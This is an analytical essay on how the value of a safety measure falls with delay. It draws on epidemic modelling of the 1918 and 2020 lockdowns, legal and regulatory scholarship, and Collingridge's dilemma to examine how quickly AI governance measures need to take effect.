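# How the value of an AI safety measure falls with delay

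## What delay costs, and where the epidemic comparison comes from

An AI safety measure is any step that a government, a company or a research group takes to reduce the harm AI might do. Examples include export controls on computer chips, licences for training very large models, a pause in development, and a company's decision to hold back a finished model. People who design such measures disagree about what they should contain and how soon they must start. Some worry that even a good rule will achieve little if it comes too late, while others worry that lawmakers will write rules before anyone understands the problem. Those who worry about delay often draw a comparison with epidemics, where a lockdown can prevent far fewer deaths if it starts a week later.

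Delay here means the time between the date when a measure could have taken effect and the date when it does. For a pause in AI development, the delay is how late the pause begins, not how much it slows AI down. A measure's decay curve shows the share of its full benefit that is left after a given delay. If a safety rule would prevent 1,000 injuries with no delay and 700 if it started a month late, its decay curve is at 70% after one month.

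### A burden that doubles

Epidemics are the clearest example of the harm delay can do, because infections compound, meaning that existing infections produce new ones. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026), a collection of ten basic mechanisms by specialists in medicine, physics and political science, describes the effect of delay using R, the average number of people each infected person infects. A measure that starts k generations of infection late has to contain an outbreak about R^k times larger. If R is 3, a delay of two generations means about nine times as many infections.

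The same rule in continuous time gives the total harm. Set the burden (the number of people ill at a given moment, say) at 1 on the day when the measure could have started. The burden grows at rate r for the length of the delay, D, and reaches e^(rD). The harm over that stretch is the area under the growth curve, (e^(rD) − 1)/r. Then the measure starts and the burden shrinks at rate s. The area under the shrinking tail is e^(rD)/s. Adding the two gives

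$$H(D) = e^{rD}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{s}\right) - \frac{1}{r}$$

The doubling time is about 0.69/r. Each doubling time of delay doubles e^(rD), and so roughly doubles the harm. The doubling is inexact only because of the 1/r at the end, which equals the harm the outbreak had already done before day zero if it had been growing at rate r all along. If that earlier harm is included, the last term disappears and each doubling time of delay exactly doubles the total.

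If an epidemic doubles every 3.5 days, a week's delay allows two doublings and multiplies the harm by about 4. If the measure, once in force, halves the burden every seven days, two-thirds of all the harm occurs after the measure begins, because the decline starts from the level the outbreak has already reached. Undoing each lost week's growth also takes two weeks of restrictions, so acting late leads to a longer lockdown as well as more casualties.

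If a burden doubles every six months, a month's delay adds about 12% to the harm, since 2^(1/6) is about 1.12. A week's delay adds less than 3%. It takes a year of delay to increase the harm as much as one week does in the epidemic. Both burdens grow exponentially, but a policymaker can judge little about the effect of delay without knowing the doubling time.

*Evaluating Incidence and Impact Estimates of the COVID-19 Outbreak from Wuhan* (2020) modelled the effect of locking down the city on 2 January 2020 instead of 23 January, the actual date. The model gave 10,989 infections for the earlier date and 239,875 for the later one. That is a 22-fold difference over three weeks, or a doubling about every 4.7 days. The model assumed that the measures would cut infectious people's daily contacts by two-thirds on either date. The paper also estimated that more than 50,000 infected travellers, most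 of them still incubating, had left the city by the time of the lockdown. The better-known estimates for England concern a single week in March 2020.

The formula has limits. It needs a measure strong enough to turn growth into decline. If R stays above 1, as Contreras and colleagues point out, the measure mostly shifts the wave to a later date. The formula also has no ceiling, and real epidemics run out of people to infect. The ceiling matters a good deal for the decay curve. Imagine an outbreak that would kill 1,000 people if nobody acted and 10 if the authorities acted at once, with deaths quadrupling for each week of delay:

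| Delay | Deaths | Deaths prevented | Share of full benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 100% |
| 1 week | 40 | 960 | 97% |
| 2 weeks | 160 | 840 | 85% |
| 3 weeks | 640 | 360 | 36% |

The first week of delay quadruples the deaths and loses 3% of the benefit, so someone who quotes only one of these figures can make the same delay sound ruinous or trivial. When harm compounds, the remaining benefit falls slowly at first and then steeply as the delay grows.

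### A setback can keep its value

Some measures reduce the quantity once but leave its growth rate unchanged. The effect of a setback like this has to be calculated differently from the effect of slower growth. If something doubles every six months and a measure halves it once, it reaches every later level one doubling time, or six months, late. The delay is the same whether the halving happens in the first year or the fifth, provided it happens before the quantity reaches the level people are worried about.

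The result barely changes for accumulated harm. Over ten doublings, a halving at the start removes 50% of the total harm, and a halving at the midpoint removes 48%, because nearly all the harm comes in the last few doublings. A halving after eight doublings still removes more than a third.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that growth is steady. If the doubling time is getting shorter, a later setback gains less time, and if growth is slowing, it gains more. The second is that the measure removes a fixed fraction of the growing quantity. If it removes a fixed amount instead, its value halves with every doubling time, so a late setback is worth as much as an early one only if it has grown in proportion to the problem. For example, a team that can isolate ten infected people halves an outbreak of 20 but makes no visible difference to an outbreak of 20,000.

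### Five shapes

Compounding and setbacks do not cover everything. Five shapes of decay curve are enough to describe most measures.

| Shape | What waiting does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Each equal wait multiplies the harm, or shrinks what a fixed effort achieves, by the same factor | A debt at compound interest: the same payment clears less of it every year |
| Straight line | Each equal wait forfeits the same amount | Mending a dripping tap |
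| Cliff | Waiting costs nothing until some event, and then everything | Getting to the station before the train leaves |
| Hump | The benefit rises for a while and then falls | Picking a tomato, which can be green, ripe or rotten |
| Flat | Waiting costs nothing | A haircut, which buys the same few weeks whenever you have it |

With a hump, the value of a measure rises with delay before it falls, so acting earlier is not always better. Influenza in United States cities in 1918 may be an example. Shapes can also combine, as in a setback, where the curve is flat until the growing quantity reaches its dangerous level and then becomes a cliff.

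### How the comparison reached AI

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew the parallel in 2020, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. A "slow takeoff" is a future in which advanced AI arrives over years instead of all at once. Krakovna used Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff could be safer because people could learn from earlier and weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that they had a problem. Krakovna argued that Covid had offered all of these opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock protective equipment or build up testing. Many people were still calling the virus "overblown" in March.

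This argument was about whether institutions respond at all, and it contains no estimate of how much harm each week of delay does. Krakovna addressed timing more directly in a comment she added after the Omicron variant appeared. She wrote that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant for political reasons, although people knew by then that prompt lockdowns work much better. Britain and Canada had then imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. She also saw some improvement, since governments generally acted faster against Omicron than they had against the original virus.

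Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two situations differ in important ways. Institutions took about two months to act on Covid, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He thought that was probably too slow for a virus but more than fast enough for a slow takeoff, where he expected people to have years. In the harm formula, two months is about 17 doublings at 3.5 days each, enough to carry a handful of infections to the ceiling, but at a six-month doubling time it is only a third of a doubling and adds 26%. Shah also argued that people can prevent misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) from ever arising, whereas in a pandemic they must mostly contain something that has already arrived. Krakovna answered that better biosecurity and less contact with wild animals can prevent pandemics too. Shah conceded that institutions had failed during Covid even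 on problems that everyone already understood, so the novelty of the virus was a poor excuse. He also expected no obvious moment of crisis with AI that would make people act faster, which weakens his reassurance about the years available.

The legal version of the argument came from *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (Malcai and Shur-Ofry, 2021). Courts in many countries test whether a restriction on liberty is proportionate to the harm it prevents, and they expect governments to try the mildest adequate measure first. Both practices suit harms that are stable or grow linearly. For harms that grow exponentially, the paper proposes an "inverse proportionality test", under which a strict measure may be easiest to justify early, when the harm is least visible, and harder to justify later. New Zealand's full lockdown before its first Covid death would pass this test. Israel's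 second border closure, in September 2020, might fail it because tens of thousands of people in the country were already infected.

Their example of a border closure shows the mechanism well. Britain had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. Ten infected arrivals would add three-quarters to an outbreak of 13 and less than a tenth of one per cent to an outbreak of 12,647. The closure would stop the same ten people on each date, so here the measure removes a fixed amount from a compounding quantity, and loses its worth exponentially. The figures also show how poorly small numbers convey speed. Malcai and Shur-Ofry describe the spread in late February as relatively slow, yet confirmed cases doubled about every 2.5 days in the first fortnight and every 3.3 days in the second. (More testing may account for part of the early rise.)

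Malcai and Shur-Ofry also argued that waiting for better data makes a measure weaker and more expensive, and that the data may not be worth the wait. A study of more than 3,000 people training at gyms in Oslo found no infections among them, and the Israeli parliament later received it as evidence that gyms were safe. But Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so the study was very weak evidence about gyms in a city with many infected people. This example gives good reason to distrust early reassurance, but less reason to think that waiting never teaches anything. Malcai and Shur-Ofry limited their test, as a rule of thumb, to risks that multiply, threaten a whole system, and spread over short time scales.

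Shur-Ofry then applied the argument to AI with the legal scholar Noam Kolt and the mathematician Reuven Cohen. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), they argue that when risks spread fast and exponentially, the costs of postponing a rule are "often multiplicative", while the costs of early action are "often linear and additive". Acting late can then cost orders of magnitude more. For example, a regulator might demand extra safeguards based on the interim results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its failures) without waiting for the final report. The cost of those safeguards is limited, but the harm from a failure that spreads from one AI system into a power or water network might not be.

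This is the most careful statement of the closing-window argument. The three write only that a similar dynamic "could apply" to AI, that the reasoning supports precaution "in certain cases", and that later work must examine particular settings. Their evidence of exponential growth is mostly growth in inputs. The computation that developers use to train models rose four- to five-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every five to six months. But their argument about the harm from delay rests on failures that cascade between connected systems, and growth in computation does not establish that failures cascade, or how fast. If they do, the relevant doubling time might be minutes, which is too short for any legislature to act, so safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

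The other half of the asymmetry is also questionable. An extra safeguard adds a fixed cost, and each day of lockdown adds a roughly fixed cost too. But when a rule slows down something useful that itself compounds, the loss compounds by the same mathematics. Kolt and colleagues mention the standard complaint that precaution gives up the gains from new technology, and reply that cost-benefit analysis can still favour precaution where risks multiply. They do not consider whether the forgone gains might multiply too.

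Kim (2026), an independent researcher, put AI numbers into such an argument using a small model in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*. He drew one S-shaped curve for the spread of AI and another for the coverage of the European Union's AI Act, and called the area between them the social burden. The AI curve had a six-month doubling time, which he took from training computation. In the model, starting the law a year earlier cut the burden by 64%, and shortening its two-year rollout to one year cut it by 30%.

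That result depends little on AI's exponential growth. The area between two such curves is close to the number of years between their midpoints, which in this model is 1.67. Starting a year earlier removes one of those years, or about 60%, while a faster rollout moves the midpoint of the law by only half a year. If AI doubles every three months and everything else stays the same, the benefit of the early start falls from 64% to 60%. So the model's decay curve is nearly a straight line, even though the model assumes exponential growth. Kim says the figures illustrate a structure and are not precise predictions.

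### Collingridge's dilemma

People worried about the timing of technology policy long before Covid. The usual reference is David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which describes a dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, when people could still steer it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Writers on AI often cite this dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on global AI governance, applies it to the question of when to act. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a similar argument without using the dilemma. It argues that market dominance and sunk infrastructure make some paths hard to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as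 much as its content.

The dilemma and the epidemic argument both count against late action, but for different reasons. In an epidemic, the burden grows during the delay. In Collingridge's account, companies, workers and customers have by then adapted to the technology and will resist a change, even if the harm per year has not grown. He also says that waiting brings knowledge, a benefit the epidemic argument mostly denies. Because waiting adds knowledge but reduces control, the value of acting rises and then falls, and the best moment comes some time after the beginning. How long after depends again on the doubling time. If a month of further testing adds 12% to the harm, a modest improvement in the rule can outweigh that, but very little that a government could have learned in one week of March 2020 would have outweighed a fourfold increase.

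Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the extreme version, in which control always comes too early or too late, is plainly wrong. Regulators cleaned up cars after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. Advocates of control often lost their first one or two attempts, then found the case easier to win as the problem grew and the technical fixes improved, so the ability to act can rise with delay. Civil aviation and nuclear power did well because a fairly small number of competent operators ran them, with layers of backup in the equipment and the training.

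But the article counts catching up late as success only if nature undergoes no sudden collapses or irreversible changes. Its list of risks that regulators have handled badly includes those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of AI.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma hopeless. He wanted decisions that people could correct easily: several technical options kept open, many small units instead of a few huge ones, and designs that tolerate mistakes. These remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected, have little to do with acting sooner. They make whatever rule comes later lose value more slowly as it is delayed.

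### Three questions for any measure

The epidemic comparison depends on whether the present stock produces the growth. Infections produce more infections, so protecting someone early also protects the people they would have infected. Chips don't produce more chips. If companies' budgets drive the growth, the curve can look just as steep, but destroying 100 chips today leaves the world only 100 chips short next year, when the total may have doubled. The difference is less clear-cut when the stock earns the money that pays for its own expansion, or is used for the research that improves it.

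The effect of delay depends on whether a measure changes the growth rate or only causes a setback. The harm formula describes a measure that turns growth into decline. A setback that removes a fixed fraction of the quantity can wait, as long as it happens before the quantity becomes dangerous. Many AI proposals fall in between and would slow growth without stopping it. If a measure that lengthens the doubling time from six months to a year starts a year late, the quantity grows fourfold in that year instead of twofold, and it stays twice as large at every later date as it would have been without the delay. Measured in doublings, that loss is half the loss from a year's delay to a measure that would have stopped growth altogether.

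How much delay matters depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Regulators could still clean up cars after a delay, but a later lockdown in Wuhan could not bring back infected travellers who had already left. Similarly, a company can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A measure meant to keep an open-weight model out of circulation therefore loses its value abruptly when the model is released.

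## England, March 2020: what one week was worth

England recorded its first Covid death on 5 March 2020, and the government acted in steps over the next three weeks. From 12 March nobody outside a hospital could get a test, as Wood and Wit (2021) note in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* That ended contact tracing in the community, since tracers need a confirmed case to start from. At about the same time the government told people with a persistent cough to isolate themselves. On 16 March it advised everyone to keep away from other people and asked households to quarantine. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March. On 23 March the prime minister announced a mandatory lockdown, which began the next day.

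The best-known estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have achieved comes from Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) built a model that sorts people by age and by stage of infection (susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered). It separates care home residents and staff from everyone else, and follows patients through hospital in detail. They fitted it to each of England's seven health-service regions, using daily deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys. Then they changed the lockdown date in the model and simulated the epidemic again.

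The model's estimate of deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July, is 48,600. With the lockdown a week earlier, the estimate is 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and with the lockdown a week later, it is 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). So locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, and locking down a week later would have added about 84,000. If growth were perfectly exponential, each week of delay would multiply deaths by the same factor. Here the factors are 1.9 and 2.7, but the intervals are wide enough that the two could be equal.

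Knock and colleagues estimate that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so the national lockdown came at a later stage of those regions' outbreaks. Delaying it by another week would have raised deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less established and had more room to grow.

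The count stops at 1 July, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of the earlier lockdown. A smaller first wave leaves more people without immunity for the second. Knock and colleagues estimate that R was 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November 2020, and would have been about 1.05 without the immunity people had acquired in the first wave. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have died in the autumn instead, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

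### Checking the arithmetic

In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method based directly on confirmed cases, with no assumptions about R or how long people stay infectious. Cases grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March, then by about 6% a day until early April, and then fell by about 4% a day. Arnold and colleagues attributed the first change to the voluntary distancing advice and the second to the lockdown, allowing for the lag before infections show up in tests. They then simulated what would have happened if both measures had come one or two weeks earlier.

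| Timing of the measures | Deaths to 1 July, Knock and colleagues | Confirmed cases to 1 June, Arnold and colleagues | Deaths to 1 June, Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks earlier | – | 10,494 | 3,075 |
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 40,947 | 11,998 |
| As it happened (modelled) | 48,600 | 158,339 | 46,393 |
| One week later | 132,800 | – | – |

In the simulation, acting one week earlier cuts cases by 74%, and acting two weeks earlier cuts them by 93%. The simulation assumes exponential growth and removes one or two weeks of it, so these percentages follow almost entirely from that assumption and are not independent evidence about the virus. At 21% growth a day, cases multiply by about 3.8 in a week (1.21^7), so acting a week earlier leaves about 26% of them. Acting two weeks earlier leaves 26% of 26%, or about 7%.

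An earlier start would also have shortened the lockdown. England spent 69 days in full lockdown before easing it on 1 June, when there were about 636 new confirmed cases a day. Arnold and colleagues estimate that with measures a week earlier, England would have reached the same level after 35 days. A week of growth at 21% a day takes almost five weeks to undo when cases fall by 4% a day. With measures two weeks earlier, daily cases would never have risen above that level. On these figures, the earlier lockdown is better for both lives and liberty, although people often describe its timing as a trade-off between them.

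Arnold and colleagues estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths, while Knock and colleagues estimate 23,000. Care homes may explain part of the gap. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to confirmed cases, which they warn makes their death figures less certain. But care homes accounted for about 28% of England's first-wave deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimate that the risk of infection there kept rising for one to four weeks after the lockdown began. An earlier lockdown might therefore have prevented a smaller share of deaths in care homes than elsewhere.

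Acting a week earlier helps less where the virus spreads more slowly. In Italy, new cases were growing by about 15% a day before the lockdown took effect. At that rate they multiply by 2.7 in a week, which implies that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 62% of them. Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020), in *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*, estimated that it would have prevented 60% of cases and 44% of deaths.

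The Chinese province of Sichuan declared an emergency on 24 January 2020, three days after detecting its first case, and had 539 confirmed cases in total. *The COVID-19 outbreak in Sichuan, China* (Liu, Bento and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a week's delay would have raised the total to 775 and four weeks' delay to 9,755, though the interval for the second figure runs from 1,856 to 26,084. The first week of delay would have added relatively few cases, probably because nearly half of the cases were people who had travelled to or from Wuhan or its province, and their number did not depend on how fast the virus spread inside Sichuan. Over the next three weeks of delay, local spread would have caused most of the growth, and the total would have more than doubled each week.

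### What the 23,000 refers to

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, adopted the estimate. It concluded that the mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have led to approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, so the inquiry adds official support for their model but no new evidence.

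Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the summary of the Inquiry's report overstated the certainty of the number by saying that modelling had "established" it (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The regulator also checked the scenario with Neil Ferguson, one of the researchers behind the model, and found that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and added that the Inquiry's findings rested on all of its evidence.

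The regulator's second point matters because, with Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving only the lockdown forward by a week would cut cases by a little under 40%, about half the effect of moving the advice forward as well. Giving the advice sooner accounts for the larger reduction, because cases were growing by 21% a day without it and by only 6% with it.

This fits another of the Inquiry's findings, which received less attention than the 23,000 figure. The Inquiry concluded that if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". By the time ministers first considered a lockdown, it was already unavoidable. Delay therefore increased the number of deaths and left the government needing a stricter measure than it would have needed earlier.

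### Were infections already falling?

These estimates all assume that the government's measures turned the epidemic around. The statistician Simon Wood has argued for several years that the lockdown, at least, probably did not. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) worked backwards from daily death counts, which are much more reliable than case counts, using the distribution of times from infection to death. He found that fatal infections were already declining before 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to decline only a day or two later than in Britain.

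The method assumes that infections change smoothly, so it might place a sudden peak too early. Wood tested this on a simulated epidemic in which infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then fell sharply overnight. His method put the peak two to three days before lockdown, although the true peak was one day before. He then relaxed the smoothness assumption around the lockdown date and concluded that his timing for the real epidemic was still sound.

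Wood and Wit rebuilt the Imperial model so that the trend in transmission could change at any time. The original allowed it to change only at 12 chosen dates, most of them dates of government announcements. They also lengthened the assumed incubation period and the time from first symptoms to hospital, where the original had used a median as if it were a mean. The first change alone lowered the estimated R to about 1 on the eve of lockdown, and all the changes together put it below 1 some days before. They concluded that the model gives "no sound basis" for saying how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

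Other data also suggest that infections peaked before the lockdown. The REACT-2 study asked a random sample of people with Covid antibodies when their symptoms had started. Wood and Wit calculate from the answers that infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown, around 15 March, a day before the main advice. This estimate relies on people's memories, and some of the symptoms they reported were probably from another illness. Wood and colleagues, in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2026), extended the death-based method to ten European countries. The start of the decline in infections coincided with the lockdown only in Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. Wood and colleagues explain that governments impose a lockdown after other measures, while cases are still rising, and that cases lag behind infections by a week or more. A lockdown will therefore seem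 to come just before the decline whether or not it caused it.

Other statisticians replied that daily deaths alone cannot support so strong a conclusion. They wanted the early peak checked against data on people's movements and use of health services, and they wanted an explanation of why infections would have fallen when they did. Some also doubted that a smooth model could capture an abrupt change.

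Wood argues well against the Imperial model's assumptions, and his dating of the peak is plausible but unsettled. Arnold and colleagues' growth rates also suggest that most of the slowdown came before the lockdown could have had much effect. But Wood's argument changes less about the harm from delay than one might expect. He thinks the lockdown drove R down further and made the wave subside faster, and he does not dispute that infections grew quickly until some point in March. Whatever turned the epidemic around would have spared England a week of that growth if it had happened a week sooner.

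It is harder to know whether the government could have brought the turning point forward by announcing its measures earlier. If people stayed at home because they had seen the news from Italy and from their own hospitals, an order issued a week earlier would have reached a less worried public and might have achieved less. The 23,000 figure is decent evidence of how many deaths a week's growth caused, but weaker evidence of how many a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented.

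### Contact tracing ran out first

Contact tracing loses its value earlier and more suddenly than a lockdown does. A lockdown applies to everyone, so it slows a large outbreak by the same proportion as a small one, but tracers have to work through cases one by one. Suppose they can handle 100 new cases a day, and new cases grow by 21% a day. When new cases reach 100 a day, the tracers can follow up all of them. A week later they can follow up 26%, and a week after that 7%. To keep following up every case, the service would have to almost quadruple its staff every week.

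Overloaded tracers also become slower. *The impact of multiple non-pharmaceutical interventions on controlling COVID-19 outbreak without lockdown*, a study of Hong Kong's third wave in the summer of 2020, uses a model in which a heavier load on tracing and testing lengthens the time between a patient's first symptoms and a confirmed result. As *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* set out long before Covid, each day's delay in tracing gives an infected contact another day to infect others, unless someone detects the infection in the meantime, and any new infections add to the tracers' load.

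Kretzschmar and colleagues (2020) modelled how delays affect contact tracing. Their results appear in a later review, *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*. They started from an outbreak that physical distancing had already slowed to an R of 1.2. Perfect tracing with no delays brought R down to 0.8, and so did tracing with 80% coverage. If people waited two days for a test, tracing could still keep R below 1, but only if it took no more than a day or reached at least 80% of contacts. With a wait of three days or more, even perfect tracing could only slow the outbreak, not end it.

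The number of cases at the start also matters. *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention through contact tracing, screening, quarantine* describes simulations by Hellewell and colleagues (2020) of outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 introduced cases. The chance of control fell as that number rose. Even a tracing system with unlimited staff does better if it starts early, because each additional chain of infection could escape control.

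These sharp limits come from models. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found 18 modelling studies in which prompt and thorough tracing could stop the virus, while slower tracing could only slow it. The 14 observational studies also supported tracing, but the review rated their evidence as very low certainty. The exact number of days is therefore open to doubt, but the existence of a limit is less doubtful, because the number of tracers is fixed while the number of cases grows.

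### Deciding when to start

When testing outside hospitals stopped, ministers also lost much of their information about the epidemic. Modelling published in November 2025 suggests that poor data does more harm to a decision to start controls than to a decision to relax them. Case counts miss many infections and arrive late. While an epidemic is growing, both faults make it look smaller than it is. If cases quadruple every week, week-old figures show a quarter of the current outbreak, and under-reporting lowers that further. While an epidemic is declining, old figures make it look larger and under-reporting makes it look smaller, so the two errors partly cancel out.

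In the Imperial model, starting the lockdown a week later adds about 84,000 deaths. Ending it two weeks sooner adds about 9,400 by December, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. So a mistake does the most harm when governments are deciding whether to start a lockdown, which is also when their information is worst. A government that waits for clear figures will usually start late, even if it acts on them the same day.

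## United States cities, 1918: when acting early did not help

In 1918, dozens of American cities acted at different points in the same influenza epidemic, so researchers can compare actual results, whereas the estimates for England depend on models of hypothetical lockdown dates. The pandemic killed about 675,000 people in the United States, or 0.66% of the population, according to *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022), and most of them died that autumn. Doctors had no effective vaccine, and cities closed schools, banned public gatherings and isolated the sick.

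Three studies published in 2007 looked for an effect of timing. *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch) compared 17 cities. Peak death rates were about 50% lower in cities that introduced several measures early, but total deaths were only about 20% lower, and that difference was less certain statistically. *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson) fitted an epidemic model to 16 cities and estimated that the measures had cut total deaths by 10–30%. The largest study, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues), covered 43 cities and 115,340 deaths above the normal level over 24 weeks from September 1918.

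Influenza reached the cities on different dates, so Markel and colleagues measured timing against each city's own epidemic. They counted the days from when weekly deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the normal rate to the city's first school closure, ban on gatherings, or compulsory isolation or quarantine. New York responded earliest, 11 days before its death rate passed that level, and St Paul responded latest, 35 days after. People typically died about ten days after catching the virus, so it had already been spreading for a while even in a city that acted on the day its death rate passed that level.

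| Median city | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Days from first measure to peak | 18 | 11 |
| Deaths per 100,000 in the peak week | 68 | 126 |
| Deaths per 100,000 over 24 weeks | 451 | 580 |

The peak was 46% lower in the earlier half and the total was 22% lower, which is close to what Hatchett and colleagues found.

### St Louis and Philadelphia

The usual illustration is a pair of cities, St. Louis and Philadelphia. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* (Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage, 2020) describes the pair as a guide for the American response to Covid. The figures here come from Markel and colleagues.

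| | Philadelphia | St Louis |
|---|---|---|
| First reported case | 27 August | 23 September |
| Death rate passes twice normal | 25 September | 7 October |
| First measure | 3 October | 8 October |
| Deaths per 100,000 in the peak week | 250 | 30 |
| Deaths per 100,000 over 24 weeks | 748 | 358 |

St Louis acted five days later than Philadelphia by the calendar, but much earlier in its epidemic. It was seven days quicker counting from the rise in deaths, and 22 days quicker counting from the first case in the table. Popular accounts such as EQ STL's *Social Distancing Worked in St. Louis 100 Years Ago* put the difference at 14 days. Philadelphia's peak death rate was eight times as high as St Louis's, but its total death rate was only twice as high.

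St Louis also kept its schools closed and its gatherings banned for about ten weeks each, much longer than most cities did, so comparing the pair can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of keeping measures in place longer. Nashville acted as promptly as St Louis, one day after its death rate passed twice normal, but kept its measures for far less time and lost 610 people per 100,000. Duration doesn't explain everything either. Kansas City acted on the day its death rate passed twice normal and had more days of measures than any other city, but still lost 580 per 100,000. Grand Rapids waited 17 days and had the lowest peak and the lowest total of all 43 cities.

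Across all the cities, the rank correlation between response time and total deaths was 0.37, where 1 would mean that cities fell in exactly the same order by response time as by death rate. So timing mattered somewhat, if the dates are right.

### Were the dates right, and did the measures save lives?

The historian John Barry thought that two of the dates were wrong. In Barry (2007), *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, he argued that New York never imposed the quarantine that made it the earliest city in the study to act. Royal Copeland, the health commissioner, had told the *New York Times* that a quarantine was in force, and Barry had repeated this in his own book. But he later found no trace of one in the health department's reports, which were detailed enough to include the number of laboratory flasks washed. Copeland's deputy, who ran quarantines,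 didn't mention one when he listed the city's measures for local doctors. Markel and colleagues replied with press reports, which Barry traced back to Copeland.

Chicago supposedly acted two days before its death rate passed twice its normal level. Barry found that by then the authorities had only banned public funerals and told teachers to inspect their pupils. They closed theatres and dance halls on day 19, when deaths were at their peak.

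Barry wondered whether errors in two such early cities could make the whole result statistically insignificant. Moving Chicago to day 19 and counting New York as the last city to act lowers the correlation between response time and total deaths from 0.37 to about 0.24, which is not significant. Leaving both cities out lowers it to 0.33, which is still significant. Barry stressed that the errors don't show the measures failed. He suggested that a spring wave of influenza had left some people in both cities immune, but neither Markel and colleagues nor the economist Robert Barro found any sign across the cities that an earlier wave had reduced deaths in the autumn.

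Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, asked whether the measures had saved lives or only spread the deaths out over time. A city with many deaths tends to keep its measures longer, which can hide their benefit. Barro tried to correct for this using each city's distance from Boston, where the autumn wave first appeared, because more distant cities had more time to prepare. In his 45 cities, longer measures clearly reduced deaths in the peak week relative to the average week. For a typical difference in duration between cities, he estimated that longer measures reduced total deaths by about 8%, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. The margin of error also includes a reduction of a little over 20%, so the estimate doesn't contradict the 2007 studies.

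Barro also separated the starting date of measures from their duration. In his simpler regression, starting a week later while keeping the same duration raised total deaths by about 8% and lowered the relative peak by about 7%, so the height of the peak itself stayed about the same. He suggests that later measures coincided better with the worst weeks. He tested Barry's objection by treating New York as having had no measures, and his main results barely changed. But he did not redo the analysis of starting dates, where the objection matters most.

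The best evidence that the measures worked comes from what happened when cities lifted them. Many cities had a second peak in deaths, and Markel and colleagues found no case where it came while the first set of measures was still in force. This compares each city with itself, so differences between cities can't explain the pattern. Medical Xpress (2021) reported a similar experience in the Swiss canton of Bern, which acted quickly against the first wave in the summer of 1918, lifted all its measures in September, and soon had a second wave.

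### Why the epidemic restarts

An epidemic needs infected people and susceptible people, meaning people who can still catch the disease. Suppose R is 2.5 while everyone is susceptible. R falls as people catch the disease and become immune. Once 60% have caught it, only 40% remain susceptible, so R is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 and the number of new infections stops growing.

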